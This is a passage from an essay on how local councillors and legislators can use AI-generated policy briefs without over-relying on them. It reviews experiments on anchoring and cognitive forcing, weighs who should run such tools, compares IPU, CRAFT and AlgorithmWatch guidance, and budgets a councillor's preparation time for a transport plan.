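Asking members for their own view before showing them the AI's suggestion has the most direct experimental support, though none of it comes from legislators. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged simulated legal cases either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, judgments made beforehand were closer to what the testimonies indicated. When the AI was right, people who saw its assessment first appeared to do better in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample.

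The comparison for wrong advice is between people who had not yet seen it and people who had, so it doesn't show that making a judgment first protects someone once the advice appears. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists still moved towards the AI's figure after making their own estimates.

The order of reading also affects how much a summary influences people. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 American adults descriptions of four consumer products. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after a set of actual reviews, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary shifted their attitudes toward its own assessment by about 0.9 points when they read it first, but by only about 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first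 or second.

Participants often underestimated the summary's influence, so a councillor can't rely on noticing it. But reading the actual reviews could displace a first impression from a summary, which suggests that a councillor who starts with the brief can still change her mind if she then reads the plan. She is less likely than a shopper to read the original, because the plan takes thirteen hours to read and four reviews take only a minute or two.

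A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before accepting advice, such as a checklist, a pause or a request to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three such designs with two simple ways of explaining an AI's recommendation, using 199 online participants. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people were less satisfied with them. The people who benefited most already tended to reason carefully.

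*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects professionals to tolerate such steps in high-stakes work but users to abandon them in routine tasks. The councillor might therefore answer the questions about Mill Road but click past those about drainage standards, even though she needs those more.

The wording of the questions may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. Reported cognitive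 load did not differ significantly between the groups.

However, the group that looked for assumptions did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who answered no questions. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result, with the assumptions group less accurate than people who answered no questions. That analysis also reversed which tasks were harder, so one set of scores may be backwards. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, a council shouldn't use this study to choose its questions.

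Asking for a view first could also make selective adherence worse. If the councillor writes "close Mill Road" before she opens the brief, she may read it mainly to find support for that position. It would probably be better to ask what she wants the plan to achieve, which options she expects to see and what evidence would change her mind. She should be able to keep her answers private, because changing a published position is politically damaging. Nobody appears to have tested this version with politicians. The exercise would take about 15 minutes. A council should introduce it with the tool, since Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

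### Who should run the tool

These safeguards depend on who can change the instructions, load the documents and read the log.

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpartisan parliamentary service | Works for all parties | Gives every member the same blind spots |
| Party groups | Members know which side it favours | Richer parties get better tools |
| The executive | Has the data and expert staff | Controls both the plan and the summary of it |
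| Commercial supplier | Offers current models cheaply | Sets the defaults and can change the model |

A nonpartisan service is the best choice to run the shared document search, source links and log. The US Congressional Budget Office shows that a legislature can use its own experts to challenge the executive's figures. But one office shouldn't write the only brief. Party groups, including the opposition, could write their own briefs from the same documents, using instructions and models they choose. Small councils could share a service, since few could pay for one alone.

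Public bodies have struggled to maintain their own tools. AlgorithmWatch reports that Britain's Redbox was handling 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, but that the government soon dropped it, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free for many departments. A parliamentary service would face the same pressure to switch to a commercial product.

Governments rarely build the models underlying their "in-house" tools. Redbox used commercial models, and Switzerland's GovGPT uses Meta's Llama. The Swiss library pilot used only open-source tools, which kept costs manageable, ran on existing computers and avoided dependence on one supplier. Whichever model a legislature uses, its own staff should control the instructions, documents and logs.

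### The main sets of guidance

The IPU wrote its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) with help from parliamentary staff in several countries. It recommends small pilots, validation by experts, systems that outsiders or staff can audit, and equal access to AI across parliament. It also urges parliaments to be "extremely cautious" about putting AI into core legislative systems, and says a named person or body should have the power to withdraw a system that fails the parliament's standards.

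The IPU's advice is more useful to a secretary-general deciding what to buy than to an officer reviewing a brief. It recommends training, user feedback and more frequent checks, but doesn't explain how to look for a missing option. The IPU also wants outputs to be explainable, which is hard to achieve because a model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the text.

Fourie and colleagues' CRAFT principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control includes staying able to work without the model and choosing the model, data and infrastructure instead of accepting a supplier's defaults. Fairness requires policymakers to ask at each stage who the model has under-represented and to look for evidence elsewhere.

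Rigour means checking the model's information against original sources. Taken literally, this would send the councillor back to most of the 400 pages, and Fourie and colleagues don't say which claims to check first. They are more practical about disclosure, asking for more detail when AI contributes to the substance than when it only improves the wording. In their own note, they disclose that a model helped collect and synthesise sources, critique the principles, draft the summary table and edit the text, which is far more informative than an "AI-assisted" label.

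AlgorithmWatch has drafted three principles: officials should treat AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, they should show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and their organisation should record and discuss its experiences with AI. These principles fit the problem of missing options best, because they cover what the AI selects as well as its errors. But AlgorithmWatch calls them tentative and is still working out how to apply them. It also accepts that, without legal requirements, only especially diligent decision-makers may follow them.

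None of the three sets of principles comes with a trial showing that it improved decisions. The IPU presents the Swiss pilot as an example of its principles in practice, but it tested a search system, not the guidelines as a whole. Neither Fourie and colleagues nor AlgorithmWatch reports a test of their principles in use.

### The transport plan again

As an illustration, if the councillor has ten hours to prepare and spends one on the brief and follow-up questions, she saves nine. She could then add the measures with the best support, starting by writing down her own aims and reading some original material before the brief.

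| Step | Extra time | Time still saved |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the brief | None | 9 hours |
| First notes her aims and the options she expects | 15 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |
| Reads 45 pages of the plan before the brief | 90 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| Checks the sources of ten important claims | 30 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| Asks again as an opponent and compares the answers | 20 minutes | 6 hours 25 minutes |

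The 45 pages should include the "Corridor 4" appendix, which the system's search might miss. An officer's review and a log would cost the council money but take little of her time.

If she had only one free evening of two and a half hours, she could write her note, read 20 pages about Mill Road, spend an hour on the brief and check ten claims. That would take 2 hours 25 minutes. She would probably still miss the neighbouring town's scheme, unless she spent the last five minutes phoning a councillor there.
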